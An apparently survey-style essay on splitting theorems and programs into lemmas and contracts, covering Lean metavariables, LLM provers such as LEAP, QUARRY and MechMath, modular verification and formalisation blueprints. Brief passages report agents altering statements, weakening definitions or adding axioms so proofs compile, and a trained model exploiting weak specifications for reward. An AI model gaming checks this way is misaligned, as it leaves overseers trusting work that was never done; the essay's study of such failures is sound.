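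The researchers wanted to follow this proof as closely as possible. They entered some of the intermediate statements as islands, and Ωmega's tactics and outside programs filled in the steps between them. Siekmann and colleagues report that the resulting plan had about 20 steps, compared with less than a dozen lines for the human proof and about 750 steps for the fully expanded one. People therefore supplied most of the ideas, and the system did most of the routine work. This division of labour helps a mathematician who already knows the proof, but the case study gives little evidence about whether Ωmega could have found it. An independent program checked the expanded proof, except for the algebraic calculations by the computer algebra system Maple, which Ωmega could not yet expand into basic inferences.

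### Metavariables in current proof assistants

Current proof assistants have the same difficulty. Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that an even prime number exists, and leaves the number open as a metavariable ?n. This gives two subgoals, "?n is even" and "?n is prime". If two workers prove them in parallel, one may choose 4 and the other 3. Lean would reject the combination, and at least one worker's effort would be wasted. Lean users call such goals coupled.

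Aesop, a proof search tool for Lean, copies coupled goals so that a choice made for one goal never commits the whole search. If it tries 4 for ?n in the first goal, it adds a copy of the second goal with 4 filled in, "4 is prime", to that branch. When the copy fails, other branches still have the original goal with ?n open, and one of them can try 2. But Aesop may have to work on a copy of the same goal for every value it tries, even if most of the work does not depend on the value.

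Pantograph, an interface that lets other programs search for proofs in Lean, reports which goals are coupled by a shared unknown and leaves the program to choose how to handle them. The program can work on independent goals separately and take coupled ones in order. Once it has chosen a value in one goal, the others contain that value and may no longer depend on each other. The order can matter a lot, but neither order works well for "?n is prime" and "?n is even", because whichever goal comes first has infinitely many candidates, nearly all of them wrong. Ωmega would suit this example better because it collects both conditions before choosing a value, provided that its solver could handle constraints about primes.

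The third approach is to require a value before splitting. If someone supplies 2 at the start, the goals become "2 is even" and "2 is prime", which workers can safely prove in parallel. Language-model provers that split a proof into separate lemmas have to do something like this, because Lean does not accept a theorem whose statement contains a metavariable. Whoever writes the lemmas then has to find the value, which may be the hardest part of the problem.

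Sometimes a more general lemma makes this unnecessary. In the theorem about sums, a worker can start on f without knowing ε1, because the statement that f has a limit covers every positive ε1. One worker could prove that f has a limit and another that g does, without agreeing on anything beforehand. Whoever combines the results could then choose ε/2 for both allowances and take the smaller of the two distances.

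## Language-model provers that split theorems into lemmas

CLAM and Ωmega could split a theorem only in ways that people had described in advance. A language model can propose a new split for any theorem, and a proof assistant can check whether the proposed lemmas imply the theorem. Provers that combine the two have improved quickly, and by 2026 some could solve every problem in a competition where half the entrants score almost nothing. The proof assistant rejects unsound splits, so the main problem for these provers is splits that are sound but don't help prove the theorem.

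### From an informal plan to a checked proof

Most of these provers follow roughly the same procedure:

1. A language model writes a plan for the proof in ordinary language.
2. It turns the plan into a proof sketch, which is a formal proof of the goal that uses some lemmas without proving them. Each missing proof has a placeholder, such as "sorry" in Lean or "admit" in Rocq.
3. The proof assistant checks that the goal follows from the lemmas.
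4. The prover tries to prove each lemma directly. If it fails, it returns to step 1 with that lemma as the new goal.
5. Once every lemma has a proof, the prover replaces the placeholders and the proof assistant checks the whole.

Step 3 guarantees that the split is sound, but not that anyone can prove the lemmas. *ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this step with a toy sketch that derives a + c ≤ b + d from the lemmas a ≤ b and c ≤ d. The sketch states no assumptions about the numbers, presumably to keep it short, so the goal is false when a is 1 and the other numbers are 0. It still passes the check, because the goal follows from the lemmas. The mistake would appear only when someone tried to prove a ≤ b.

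Step 5 also needs care because, as Liu and colleagues warn, a file can compile without proving the intended lemma. An agent may have changed the statement, weakened a definition or added an axiom. Their system therefore compares the finished file with the original, and the only changes it allows are the proof itself and new imports from two trusted libraries.

The procedure goes back to *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022), by Albert Jiang and colleagues. Their system wrote a proof sketch in Isabelle and passed the gaps to automated provers, without splitting them further. The sketches raised the success rate on competition problems from 20.9% to 39.3%. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) used splitting mainly to produce training data. A large general model split theorems into lemmas, a smaller model proved the lemmas, and the developers trained a prover on the combined proofs. The trained prover solved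 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, which are drawn largely from school competitions, but only 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam, a much harder competition for university students in North America. Later that year Hilbert, which splits lemmas repeatedly, solved 99.2% of miniF2F and 70% of a slightly larger set of Putnam problems.

Newer systems have overtaken both. In *LEAP*, Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) ran Hilbert on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, where the median human score was 2 points out of 120. With two runs of up to seven days each, Hilbert solved four. LEAP, Axiom and Numina-Lean-Agent have each solved all 12. Such scores depend heavily on the budget. In *MechMath*, Qiu, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave Hilbert $100 per problem, and it solved only one, which it had failed to solve in the longer test.

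### LEAP's graph of alternative splits

LEAP comes mainly from researchers at Google and uses only a general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When this model wrote each proof in one pass, it solved none of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, even with 128 attempts at each. LEAP solved all 12 with two runs per problem.

A missing plan was probably not the main reason the single attempts failed. On another set of problems, Kung and colleagues gave the model a correct informal proof to translate into Lean. In 128 attempts per problem, it solved no more problems than it had without the informal proof. They conclude that the hard part is writing a long, completely correct formal proof in one go.

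LEAP first tries to prove a goal directly, revising the proof in response to Lean's error messages. If this fails, it proposes a way to split the goal into lemmas and stores the split in a graph. A goal can have several splits, and only one of them has to succeed. A split succeeds only when all its lemmas have proofs.

Suppose a goal can be split into either lemmas 1 and 2 or lemmas 2 and 3. If LEAP proves lemma 2 but gets stuck on lemma 1, it can turn to the second split, where only lemma 3 remains. A prover that kept a separate tree for each split would have to prove lemma 2 again. A shared record like LEAP's saves exponentially many tasks on some specially constructed problems. LEAP can also add lemmas that the current split doesn't need, in case they are useful further down.

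To test the system on harder material, Kung and colleagues built Lean-IMO-Bench, which has 30 basic and 30 advanced problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The table shows the percentage that each prover solved. Gemini alone had 128 attempts per problem.

| Prover | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, single attempts | 20.0% | 3.3% |
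| Hilbert | 36.6% | 6.6% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.7% | 43.3% |
| LEAP without shared lemmas | 73.3% | 40.0% |
| LEAP | 83.3% | 56.7% |

When branches could share lemmas, LEAP solved three more basic problems (83.3% instead of 73.3%) and five more advanced ones (56.7% instead of 40.0%). These differences are small enough that chance may explain some of the improvement. But LEAP did at least as well with sharing in every category, and sharing should help most on harder problems, which tend to have longer proofs.

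LEAP solved all 30 problems in algebra and number theory. Of the 18 it failed to solve, 12 were in geometry, which is hard to express in Lean without special tools. The other six were advanced combinatorics problems, where sharing lemmas made no difference.

Splitting also worked on much longer proofs. People supplied an informal proof about a problem posed by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, and LEAP turned one part of it, roughly 20 pages long, into more than 5,000 lines of Lean. Without access to any reference proofs, LEAP also proved nine research problems from Paul Erdős's collection, all of which another AI system had already solved.

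### A sound split that made no progress

Before LEAP adds a split to its graph, a language model checks whether the lemmas are relevant, easier than the goal, and a plausible route to a proof. Kung and colleagues tested LEAP without this check on Putnam problem A5, which had taken the full system the longest and needed two runs. All eight attempts failed.

In one failed search, part of which was published, LEAP had to show that two sets of permutations, A and B, were the same size. It could use the facts that A is the same size as another set, A′, and that B is the same size as a set B′. It took these steps.

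| | Statement | How LEAP proposed to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Original goal | A and B are the same size | from the lemma in the next row and the two facts |
| Intermediate lemma | A′ and B′ are the same size | from the subgoal in the next row and the same two facts |
| New subgoal | A and B are the same size | still open |

Lean correctly accepted both steps, because a proof of the new subgoal would prove the other two statements. But the new subgoal is the original goal with a different name. LEAP treated it as a new task and repeated the split until its budget ran out.

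Each step looks reasonable on its own. Proofs about counting often replace a set with another of the same size, and a worker who saw only the intermediate lemma could sensibly do the same. The worker would also need to see the original goal to notice that the steps are circular. A worker with limited context may therefore be able to check that a split is sound but not whether it makes progress.

The numbers from this test are weak evidence that the reviewer helps, because they cover only one problem. If LEAP's first run on A5 failed and its second succeeded, one of the ten runs succeeded. Even if the reviewer made no difference, there was a one-in-five chance that the success would be in one of the two reviewed runs. The published steps are better evidence, since they show exactly how a run wasted its budget. But a simple program could have caught this mistake by comparing each new subgoal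 with every goal above it. A reviewer is more useful when a lemma restates the goal in a different form or is harder than the goal, because an exact comparison would miss both.

### Estimating which lemmas will be hard

*Planning to Hammer* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes QUARRY, a prover for Rocq that rejects a split if one of its lemmas is identical to the current goal. This check alone would not have caught LEAP's circle, which returned to its starting point after two steps. QUARRY mainly guards against useless splits by estimating how hard the lemmas are.

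QUARRY does most of its proving with CoqHammer, a tool that passes a goal to outside provers and rebuilds their proofs in Rocq. CoqHammer is good at combining known facts but does poorly on induction and long chains of steps. When it fails, a language model proposes up to eight ways to split the goal into lemmas, and Rocq discards the invalid ones. QUARRY scores each remaining split by the estimated difficulty of its hardest lemma and commits to the one with the lowest score. By default it doesn't go back to try the others, so a bad choice usually ends the attempt.

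One of the theorems is about a network in which the degree of a node is its number of neighbours. If the highest degree is n, and v and x are two different nodes of degree n that are not neighbours, then removing x leaves the highest degree at n. GPT-5.2 wrote eight complete proofs, all with the right strategy of showing that the new highest degree is at most n and at least n. Rocq rejected all eight because of errors in the details, such as references to lemmas that didn't exist. QUARRY used the same strategy but stated the lemmas it needed.

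| Lemma | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|
| Removing a node never raises the highest degree | 0.12 |
| Removing x doesn't change the neighbours of other nodes, except that x is no longer among them | 0.34 |
| Removing a node that is not a neighbour of v leaves the degree of v unchanged | 0.38 |
| The highest degree is at least the degree of any node | 0.51 |

This split scored 0.51, the difficulty of its hardest lemma. An alternative scored 0.89 because one of its lemmas needed a complicated induction. CoqHammer proved the first lemma directly, and QUARRY split the other three further.

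The difficulty estimate is a weighted sum of 28 simple features, such as the length of the goal and the number of assumptions. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights by comparing successful and failed splits on 200 goals from other projects. Ranking splits this way raised the number of proved theorems from 51 to 55 and from 49 to 52 on two sets of 100, and from 7 to 9 on a harder set of 58. Ranking by the average difficulty of the lemmas was no better than not ranking, because the average can be low even when one lemma is hard enough to make the whole split fail.

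Having several proposed splits mattered much more than ranking them. With one proposal per goal, QUARRY proved 38, 35 and 4 theorems on the three sets. With eight unranked proposals, it proved 51, 49 and 7. Most of this gain probably came from having more chances to find a split that Rocq accepts.

QUARRY's estimate reflects a lemma's form but not whether the lemma is true. A short false lemma may therefore look easy, and the prover would waste time on it before stopping.

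### Rejecting lemmas that are false

MechMath, the system of Qiu and colleagues, checks for false lemmas directly and also splits theorems in a different way. A language model writes a complete Lean proof and tries to correct the errors. If some remain after several rounds, a program replaces a faulty part with a placeholder and runs Lean again. It replaces only one part at a time because a single mistake can produce many error messages on later lines that are correct. When the file compiles, each placeholder becomes a subgoal, and the correct parts of the failed proof are kept.

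A language model then checks each subgoal for counterexamples and missing assumptions. In one case, MechMath was trying to prove that

x × (π − x) / π ≤ sin x

for every x from 0 to π. For x up to π/2, it planned to show that the left side is at most 2x/π, and that 2x/π is at most sin x. The second inequality is a standard result, so the first became a subgoal.

But the first inequality is false for every x between 0 and π − 2, or about 1.14. At x = 0.5, for example, the left side is about 0.420 and 2x/π is about 0.318. The original theorem is still true. At x = 0.5, sin x is about 0.479. The split was sound, because the two inequalities would together prove the theorem for these values of x, but the first could not be proved. After the reviewing model found the counterexample, MechMath returned to the whole proof and revised the argument.

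This check works best when a false lemma has an easy counterexample. It also doesn't measure progress, since a lemma that only restates the goal can be true. So when a subgoal leads to an identical subgoal, MechMath goes back to trying to prove it directly, and gives up after a fixed number of such returns.

### Learning from a failed subgoal

ProsaBuddy tries to improve a split after it fails. Liu and colleagues built it to prove lemmas about real-time systems, computer systems that have to respond before a deadline. One agent splits a lemma and gives the subgoals to others. An agent that fails reports what went wrong and what information was missing. The first agent then revises the split but keeps every subgoal that already has a proof. For example, if subgoal A succeeds and B fails, it may split B into C and D and keep A. Like CLAM's proof critics, ProsaBuddy uses a failure to decide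 what to change, but its agents don't need a fixed list of possible failures.

A failure report can help only if the agents act on it, so ProsaBuddy has a separate program that compares the state of the proof before and after each important step. If the agents keep working on the same part and produce nothing new, the program warns them and can block further attempts until something has changed.

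Liu and colleagues also tried to draw general lessons from past failures. They had a language model read records of attempts to prove 65 lemmas, which yielded 17 reusable skills for writing proofs. When they tried to derive advice about splitting in a similar way, the results were poor, and they wrote that advice by hand. They suggest that the impact of a split is "non-local and diffuse", so the model had trouble connecting a failure with the earlier choice that caused it. An error in a single proof step, by contrast, usually shows up immediately.

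QUARRY's training partly avoided this difficulty. Its developers attempted all the recorded splits of a goal, including those QUARRY would normally have skipped, and noted which ones succeeded. They could then compare splits of the same goal without tracing the cause of each failure. This takes much more computation, and the resulting scores gave only a modest improvement.

### Does splitting or feedback do the work?

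LEAP, MechMath and ProsaBuddy also let a model see error messages and try again, so their scores do not measure how much splitting adds. All three teams tested the effect of splitting more directly. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| Test | Separate attempts without feedback | Feedback without splitting | Feedback and splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, 30 basic problems | 6 | 11 | 25 |
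| MechMath, 4 Putnam problems | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| ProsaBuddy, 24 lemmas | not tested | 14 | 17 |

The first comparison probably exaggerates the effect of splitting. The version without splitting made one attempt and up to 20 revisions, while LEAP had two complete runs and could try many more proofs in each. The other two comparisons are fairer because each version of MechMath could call the model 128 times per problem, and each version of ProsaBuddy could use 50 million tokens per lemma. In both cases, the version with feedback but no splitting solved most of the problems that the full system solved, and splitting added a few harder ones.

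ProsaBuddy also benefited from skills and tools that have little to do with splitting. A general coding agent with the same language model solved three of the 24 lemmas. ProsaBuddy without splitting solved 14, and ProsaBuddy with splitting but without its proof-writing skills solved 12.

Splitting a theorem can save work or add to it. On Putnam problem A4, MechMath took 114 minutes and cost $20, while repeatedly repairing a single proof took 518 minutes and cost $56. MechMath gives each subgoal a fresh, short context, whereas the repair method keeps adding error messages to one long context. With ProsaBuddy, splitting added work on three difficult lemmas that a single agent could also prove. The table shows the tokens used, in millions.

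| Lemma | One run without splitting | Cheapest of five runs with splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 29 |
| 2 | 21 | 36 |
| 22 | 9 | 23 |

The single agent could not prove three other lemmas. The full system proved one of these in all five repeated runs, so its success was probably not luck. Splitting therefore seems worth the extra work when a single agent would otherwise get stuck. Agents often cannot tell in advance whether they will get stuck, which is a good reason to try a direct proof first, as LEAP and QUARRY do.

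Numina-Lean-Agent is the most interesting comparison because it has no explicit tree or graph of lemmas. It is a general coding agent that can use Lean and decides how to organise its work. Its proofs still contain many lemmas, with Qiu and colleagues reporting an average of 17 per problem on 11 of the Putnam problems and 77 on A5. Its success shows that a prover can manage without a fixed procedure for splitting problems. This is not evidence that splitting is unnecessary, because the agent was free to split a problem when this seemed useful.

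Whether a fixed procedure helps seems to depend on the model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Numina-Lean-Agent solved 20 of the 60 problems in Lean-IMO-Bench, compared with 42 for LEAP. With Claude Opus 4.5 as its main model, it solved 36, so the choice of model accounted for most of the difference. LEAP's developers ran this comparison and had to adapt Numina-Lean-Agent to run on Gemini alone, so more careful tuning might have improved its score with Gemini. But the result fits those from *WybeCoder*, where splitting also helped some models and hindered others.

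A good procedure cannot make up for a weak model. Qiu and colleagues tried MechMath with several models on four Putnam problems. The strongest, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, solved all four. DeepSeek 3.2, Seed 2.0 Pro and Kimi K2.5 solved one each. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to these three models' limited ability to write Lean.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a far larger example of agents working on a single problem. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, which settled one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 autonomous agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's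 mathematicians.

According to OpenAI figures quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the agents reached their solution after about 88 hours. They sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem, an average of 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent. A simple tree of 10,000 workers, each receiving one question and returning one answer, would produce only about 20,000 messages. If OpenAI's figure counts messages between agents, the agents communicated far more than workers in such a tree would.

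After the agents found the proof, writing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Lean therefore seems to have checked mainly the finished argument, whereas LEAP uses Lean to check every split during the search. The agents must have had some other way of deciding which partial results to rely on, but the figures do not show what it was or how the agents divided the work.

雷峰网's *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题？*, an article on a Chinese technology news site, describes a division of labour in which some agents looked for suitable shapes of flow, some tried ranges of parameters, some searched for lemmas, and others worked out why particular approaches had failed. It also describes conditions that interacted strongly, so that a change made to satisfy one could violate another that the agents had already met. This is a plausible way to organise such a search, but the article gives no source for the agents'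 roles, so it is very weak evidence of what they did.

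## Verified programs and large formal proofs: the statements that join the parts

Programmers have proved large programs correct, and mathematicians have formalised long proofs, by dividing the work among people who each understand only part of it. They can do this because exact statements (contracts in programs, lemmas in proofs) specify what each part provides to the others. A program can check that every part satisfies its statement. Finding statements that fit together is often harder, and no program can check whether they mean what people intended.

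### Contracts between procedures

A procedure is a named piece of a program that other pieces can call. Its contract has a precondition, which must hold before the call, and a postcondition, which the procedure guarantees when it returns. In modular verification, a program called a verifier checks each procedure against its contract. Where one procedure calls another, the verifier proves the precondition and then assumes the postcondition, without using the other procedure's code. A programmer can therefore rewrite a procedure without rechecking its callers, as long as it still meets the same contract.

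Here are contracts for two procedures. The first adds up the digits of a number, and the second finds the whole part of a square root.

| Procedure | Requires | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| digitSum(n) | n ≥ 0 | result ≤ n |
| root(m) | m ≥ 0 | result² ≤ m < (result + 1)² |

Both procedures meet their contracts. For 47, digitSum gives 11 and root gives 3. But a program that computes root(digitSum(n)) fails verification, because the verifier must show that digitSum's result is at least 0, and the contract guarantees only that it is at most n. The contract would allow digitSum(47) to be −5. Adding "result ≥ 0" to digitSum's contract solves the problem. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the same omission in a contract for a correct digitSum procedure, where it made a whole chain of procedures fail.

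With the weak contract, the split is still sound, because the verifier checks every call and never accepts a program that breaks a contract. But the split is useless, because a correct program can't be proved correct with those contracts.

A contract can also guarantee or require too much. *VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways contracts fail to fit. In its example, a program, `main`, calls `reverse` to reverse a list, and `reverse` calls `swap` to exchange two elements at a time.

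| What is wrong | Example | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| The called procedure guarantees too little | reverse guarantees nothing about the new order, so main can't prove that 1, 2, 3 became 3, 2, 1 | the postcondition of reverse |
| The called procedure requires too much | swap requires that the first position not come before the second, but reverse calls it with positions 0 and 2 | the precondition of swap |
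| The caller requires too little | reverse doesn't require that the list's memory is valid, so it can't meet swap's precondition | the precondition of reverse, and perhaps of everything that calls it |

One repair can make another necessary. For reverse to guarantee more, swap may also have to guarantee more, or main may have to meet stricter requirements. Most earlier systems that use language models to write contracts start with the procedures that call no others and work up to their callers. These systems have no good way to revise a finished contract when a caller later needs something different.

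VERDICT gives every procedure its own agent. Each agent assumes provisional contracts for the procedures it calls, so it can start immediately. It negotiates changes later by sending requests to the agents for those procedures and new contracts to the agents for its callers. The guarantee from Lin and colleagues covers the parts of a program where every agent has proved all its obligations against the current contracts and no change is pending.

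They tested VERDICT on a 20,423-line program that reads the certificates websites use to identify themselves. The program has 210 procedures and call chains up to 16 levels deep. With Claude Opus 4.5, VERDICT proved all the checks for runtime errors, such as invalid memory access, in under six hours on average. It also proved 91% of the contract clauses and other annotations that the agents had written. The better of two earlier systems proved 58% of the runtime checks in about 70 hours. These proofs show that the program won't crash in certain ways, but not that it reads certificates correctly.

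Deep chains of calls seem to cause more trouble than the number of procedures does. Two of the test programs are similar in size, with 55 and 53 procedures, but their call chains reach 3 and 10 levels respectively. SpecSyn, an earlier system, proved 95% of the runtime checks in the program with shorter chains and 45% in the one with longer chains, while VERDICT proved all of them in both. The programs differ in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern if the main difficulty is fitting contracts together.

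### When two parts rely on each other

In these examples, one procedure relies on another but not vice versa, whereas programs that run at the same time often rely on each other. Assume-guarantee reasoning describes each part by what it guarantees if the rest of the system behaves as assumed. If part A guarantees P unconditionally and part B guarantees Q whenever P holds, then P and Q both hold. But if A guarantees P only when Q holds, and B guarantees Q only when P holds, neither P nor Q follows, because both guarantees are true when P and Q are both false.

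Suppose two programs each hold a number, and at every step each copies the number the other held a step earlier. Each program's guarantee is that its number is never negative, provided the other's never is. If both numbers start at 0, they stay at 0, and if both start at −1, they stay at −1. In the second case neither program breaks its guarantee, because the other's number is negative too.

Induction over time rules this out. It needs two stronger facts about each program: its number is not negative at the start, and its number is not negative at step t + 1 if the other's was not negative at step t. Neither number is then negative at step 0, so neither is negative at step 1 or any later step. Each program must rely only on what the other has already done. If each number had to equal the other's number at the same step, both could be −1 at every step after the start. Jayadev Misra and Mani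 Chandy published a proof rule of this kind for communicating processes in 1981.

The argument works for guarantees that something bad never happens, because one part would have to fail first, and at that moment the other has not yet failed. It does not work for guarantees that something will eventually happen. For example, two companies that each promise to pay once the other has paid can both keep their promises and wait for ever.

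A procedure that calls itself raises the same problem. Suppose f(n) only calls f(n) and returns the result, and its contract guarantees that the result is 7. If the verifier assumes that the inner call returns 7, the outer call returns 7 as well, so the code appears to meet its contract, even though f never returns. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, therefore also requires some quantity that gets smaller with each call and can't shrink forever. The call to f(n) fails this test because n stays the same.

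### Language models as authors of contracts

Xu and colleagues tested whether language models could write contracts that fit together. They took Python functions from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and joined two to five of them in a chain, so each function's output became the next one's input. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the chains into Dafny, and the researchers kept 300 that passed the verifier, so every program had at least one set of contracts that worked. They then removed the contracts and asked 13 models to write new ones.

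The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced contracts that passed for 3.7% of the programs in one attempt and 7% in eight. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 3.3% in eight attempts, and no other model exceeded 2%. The paper gives an average of 3.69%, but the scores in its table average about 1.3%. The later conference version, *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), added 100 programs with more complicated patterns of calls and reported a best score of 2% on the chains.

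Xu and colleagues contrast these results with success rates above 58% on earlier tests with single procedures. The contrast exaggerates how much joining procedures lowers success rates, because the tasks also differ in other ways. The single-procedure test on which they modelled theirs kept the contracts and removed the annotations inside the code. Xu and colleagues also deliberately chose complicated functions. In 39% of the 900 failures they classified, contracts did not carry the necessary facts from one procedure to the next. In 22% the code and its annotations contradicted each other, and in 14% the model lost track of an inductive argument, for example about a loop. Both of these mistakes can happen within a single procedure. The remaining 25% included syntax errors and timeouts.

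The models also could not revise their contracts in response to the verifier. Claude Sonnet 4 had translated 564 of the original 1,200 chains into programs that passed, working in small fragments with up to ten rounds of corrections. The same model restored contracts for only 3.3% of the selected programs when it had to write all the contracts at once. The tasks differ, since the translator could also change the code, but the gap suggests that the scores reflect the lack of feedback more than a permanent limit.

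Xu and colleagues attributed the failures to the architecture of language models, but later results make that unlikely. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 232 programs from the benchmark and also removed the annotations inside loops, which should make the task harder. GPT-5.1 succeeded on 11% of the programs in one attempt and 23% in eight. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the programs were selected differently, but they are far from zero. Models do much better when the statements are already in place and only the proofs are missing. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), which tests proofs about system software written in Rust, reports success rates from 17% to 94% for different models in the same simple agent.

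Huang and colleagues also found a way to train models to write stronger contracts. A verifier alone can't teach models to do this, because it accepts even a contract that guarantees nothing. In their example, a procedure finds the largest number in a list, but its contract might guarantee only that the result is no smaller than any number in the list. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, this would allow the answer 100, so a caller that needs a number from the list can't prove that it will get one. The researchers ran each program on sample inputs, changed the outputs to wrong ones, and rewarded the model for contracts that ruled out the wrong outputs.

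A small model trained with this reward wrote contracts that passed for 16.8% of the programs in eight attempts, compared with 11.2% before the training and 14.2% with a cruder reward for strong contracts. The difference between the two rewards is only six programs, but it fits the explanation that stronger contracts help callers. Removing the new reward also lowered the success rate in a smaller model.

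### Splitting a proof and managing a program

In verified programming, the agent may be writing the code as well as the proof, and a change to the code changes what it has to prove, whereas a mathematical theorem stays fixed when a prover splits it into lemmas. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) therefore divides the work between two programs. An inner program proves one statement by splitting it into smaller ones, as the prover Hilbert does. An outer program manages the whole Lean file, including the code, the definitions and the helper lemmas.

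Lean checks the recombined proof as well as the pieces, since a lemma that passes alone can still clash with names or definitions in the file. When a proof fails, a language model classifies the problem. A small error stays with the inner program, which can repair it or try a different split. If the proof needs a missing helper lemma, or the code makes its specification hard to prove, the failure goes to the outer program. A worker that saw only the failed statement could use its whole budget on a problem that another worker had to fix.

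On 26 tasks that a simple prover had failed, Tan's full system solved 69%, while repeatedly repairing a single attempt solved 46%. The difference is only six tasks, and the full system also had extra tools, so the result is weak evidence for the separation itself. On a larger set, the system solved 7 of 42 tasks that had remained unsolved. Tan also built a test from the verification of a cryptography library that the messaging app Signal uses. This test is the closest of the three to a real project, and the results on it were still poor.

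### Blueprints for mathematical proofs

Large projects in formal mathematics often begin with a blueprint, a document that divides a known proof into definitions and lemmas and explains each one in ordinary language. Software turns the blueprint into a graph of how the statements depend on each other, with colours marking those already stated or proved in the proof assistant Lean. Once a lemma is stated in Lean, a volunteer can prove it without knowing the rest of the argument. Lean then checks the proof, so the organisers don't need to know or trust the volunteer.

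In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal proof of a theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved. He considered the theorem very important, but he had small doubts about the proof and suspected that few people had checked it in detail. The resulting project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, proved the most difficult intermediate theorem within about six months and finished the whole proof in July 2022. According to Tan, a team of experts took a month just to state that intermediate theorem in Lean. They had to define every object it mentions before anyone could begin to prove it.

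The statements kept changing during the work. Johan Commelin, who led the project, found that a simpler construction could replace a sophisticated one in the published argument, so the team didn't have to formalise a difficult result about the sophisticated one. Scholze reported in June 2021 that the original proof was correct apart from small imprecisions, but that one of these had worried him. It concerned an object with many representatives, whose size is defined as the greatest lower bound of their sizes. There may be no representative with exactly that size, just as there is no smallest number greater than 1. Some steps therefore had to use a slightly larger representative, and the estimates had to allow for the difference.

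The repair was minor. But Scholze noted that the constants in the proof had little room to spare, so a lemma with a much worse constant might have broken the whole argument. Someone who proved that lemma in isolation would have had no reason to see a problem. The constants in a lemma's statement work like a contract. They have to be achievable for whoever proves the lemma and strong enough for everyone who uses it.

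The second project was much faster. In November 2023 Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved a version of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. It concerns a set A of equal-length strings of 0s and 1s, which are added position by position without carrying. If adding pairs from A gives at most K times as many strings as A contains, then A can be covered by at most 2K^12 shifted copies of some group no larger than A. Tao organised a formalisation with a blueprint, and volunteers completed it in about three weeks. They had to build a basic theory of entropy, a measure of uncertainty that the proof relies on, because Lean's mathematical library did not yet have one.

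When Jyun-Jie Liao improved the exponent from 12 to 11, the participants updated the formal proof within days. Most of the lemmas did not depend on the exact number, and Lean identified the steps that no longer worked. With an ordinary paper, someone would have had to reread the whole argument to be sure of finding all of those steps.

Both projects are strong evidence that many people can check a long argument in pieces, but much weaker evidence that people can discover one that way, since the authors had already found the proofs and knew most of the lemmas. Even then, no one could fix the split at the beginning and simply hand out the pieces.

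### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Once a verifier has accepted a whole program, nobody has to review the contracts between its internal procedures, because a badly chosen one did no harm to the final proof. But people still have to read the contract for the whole program, with every definition it uses, and decide whether it describes what they wanted.

That contract can easily leave out a requirement. Huang and colleagues discuss an example from an existing dataset, the contract for a procedure that looks for an item with a given name. It guarantees only that if the answer is "found", such an item exists, so a procedure that always answered "not found" would satisfy it.

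Such omissions become more serious when developers train models against a verifier. In one of Tan's experiments, the average reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1% during training, but the model had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model respond to the verifier's messages, the success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

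*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how many wrong specifications remain after careful automatic checks. The researchers had language models translate 3,037 programming exercises into Lean. Most specifications had two forms, a mathematical description of a correct answer and a separate test that a computer could run on examples. All the specifications passed those tests and a review by language models. The researchers then looked for remaining errors in three ways.

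| Further check | Exercises examined | Exercises with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to prove that the two forms agree | 3,037 | 31 (1%) |
| Experts comparing every part with the original exercise | 300 | 21 (7%) |
| Trying to prove that the sample solution is correct | the same 300 | 1 more |

Nine of the errors the experts found were misreadings that appeared in both forms. A proof that the two forms agree can't expose such a mistake, just as voting can't correct an error that most voters make. If the 300 exercises are typical, the full collection would contain about 90 such misreadings, roughly three times the number of exercises in which the first check found any error.

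A formal proof can also establish the right theorem by a different argument from the one someone wanted to check. The sixth proposition in Euclid's *Elements* is that a triangle with two equal angles also has two equal sides. Euclid supposes that one side is longer, cuts off the excess and derives a contradiction. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives another proof, which places a mirror image of the triangle on top of the original. Lean accepts both, so a successful check of the second would not show whether Euclid's reasoning was valid.

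Their system, Pistis, instead turns each sentence of a written proof into a formal statement and proves these in order, using the earlier results that the text cites. In the first three books of the *Elements*, it helped them find 33 unproved assumptions, 17 other gaps and two wrong citations. One citation in the English edition refers to the proposition about halving an angle where the argument needs the one about halving a line. Pistis also rejected a proof by a language model that wrongly described an angle as a right angle. The theorem was true, so an ordinary prover could have found another proof and missed the mistake.

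To supervise only the outcome of reasoning, people need to compare one formal statement and its definitions with what they intended. Supervising the process as well means comparing every sentence of the argument with its formal translation. In Pistis, a person or a language model does this one sentence at a time, and Lean can't detect a mistake in that comparison.

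## Debate over long arguments when no one can find the faulty step

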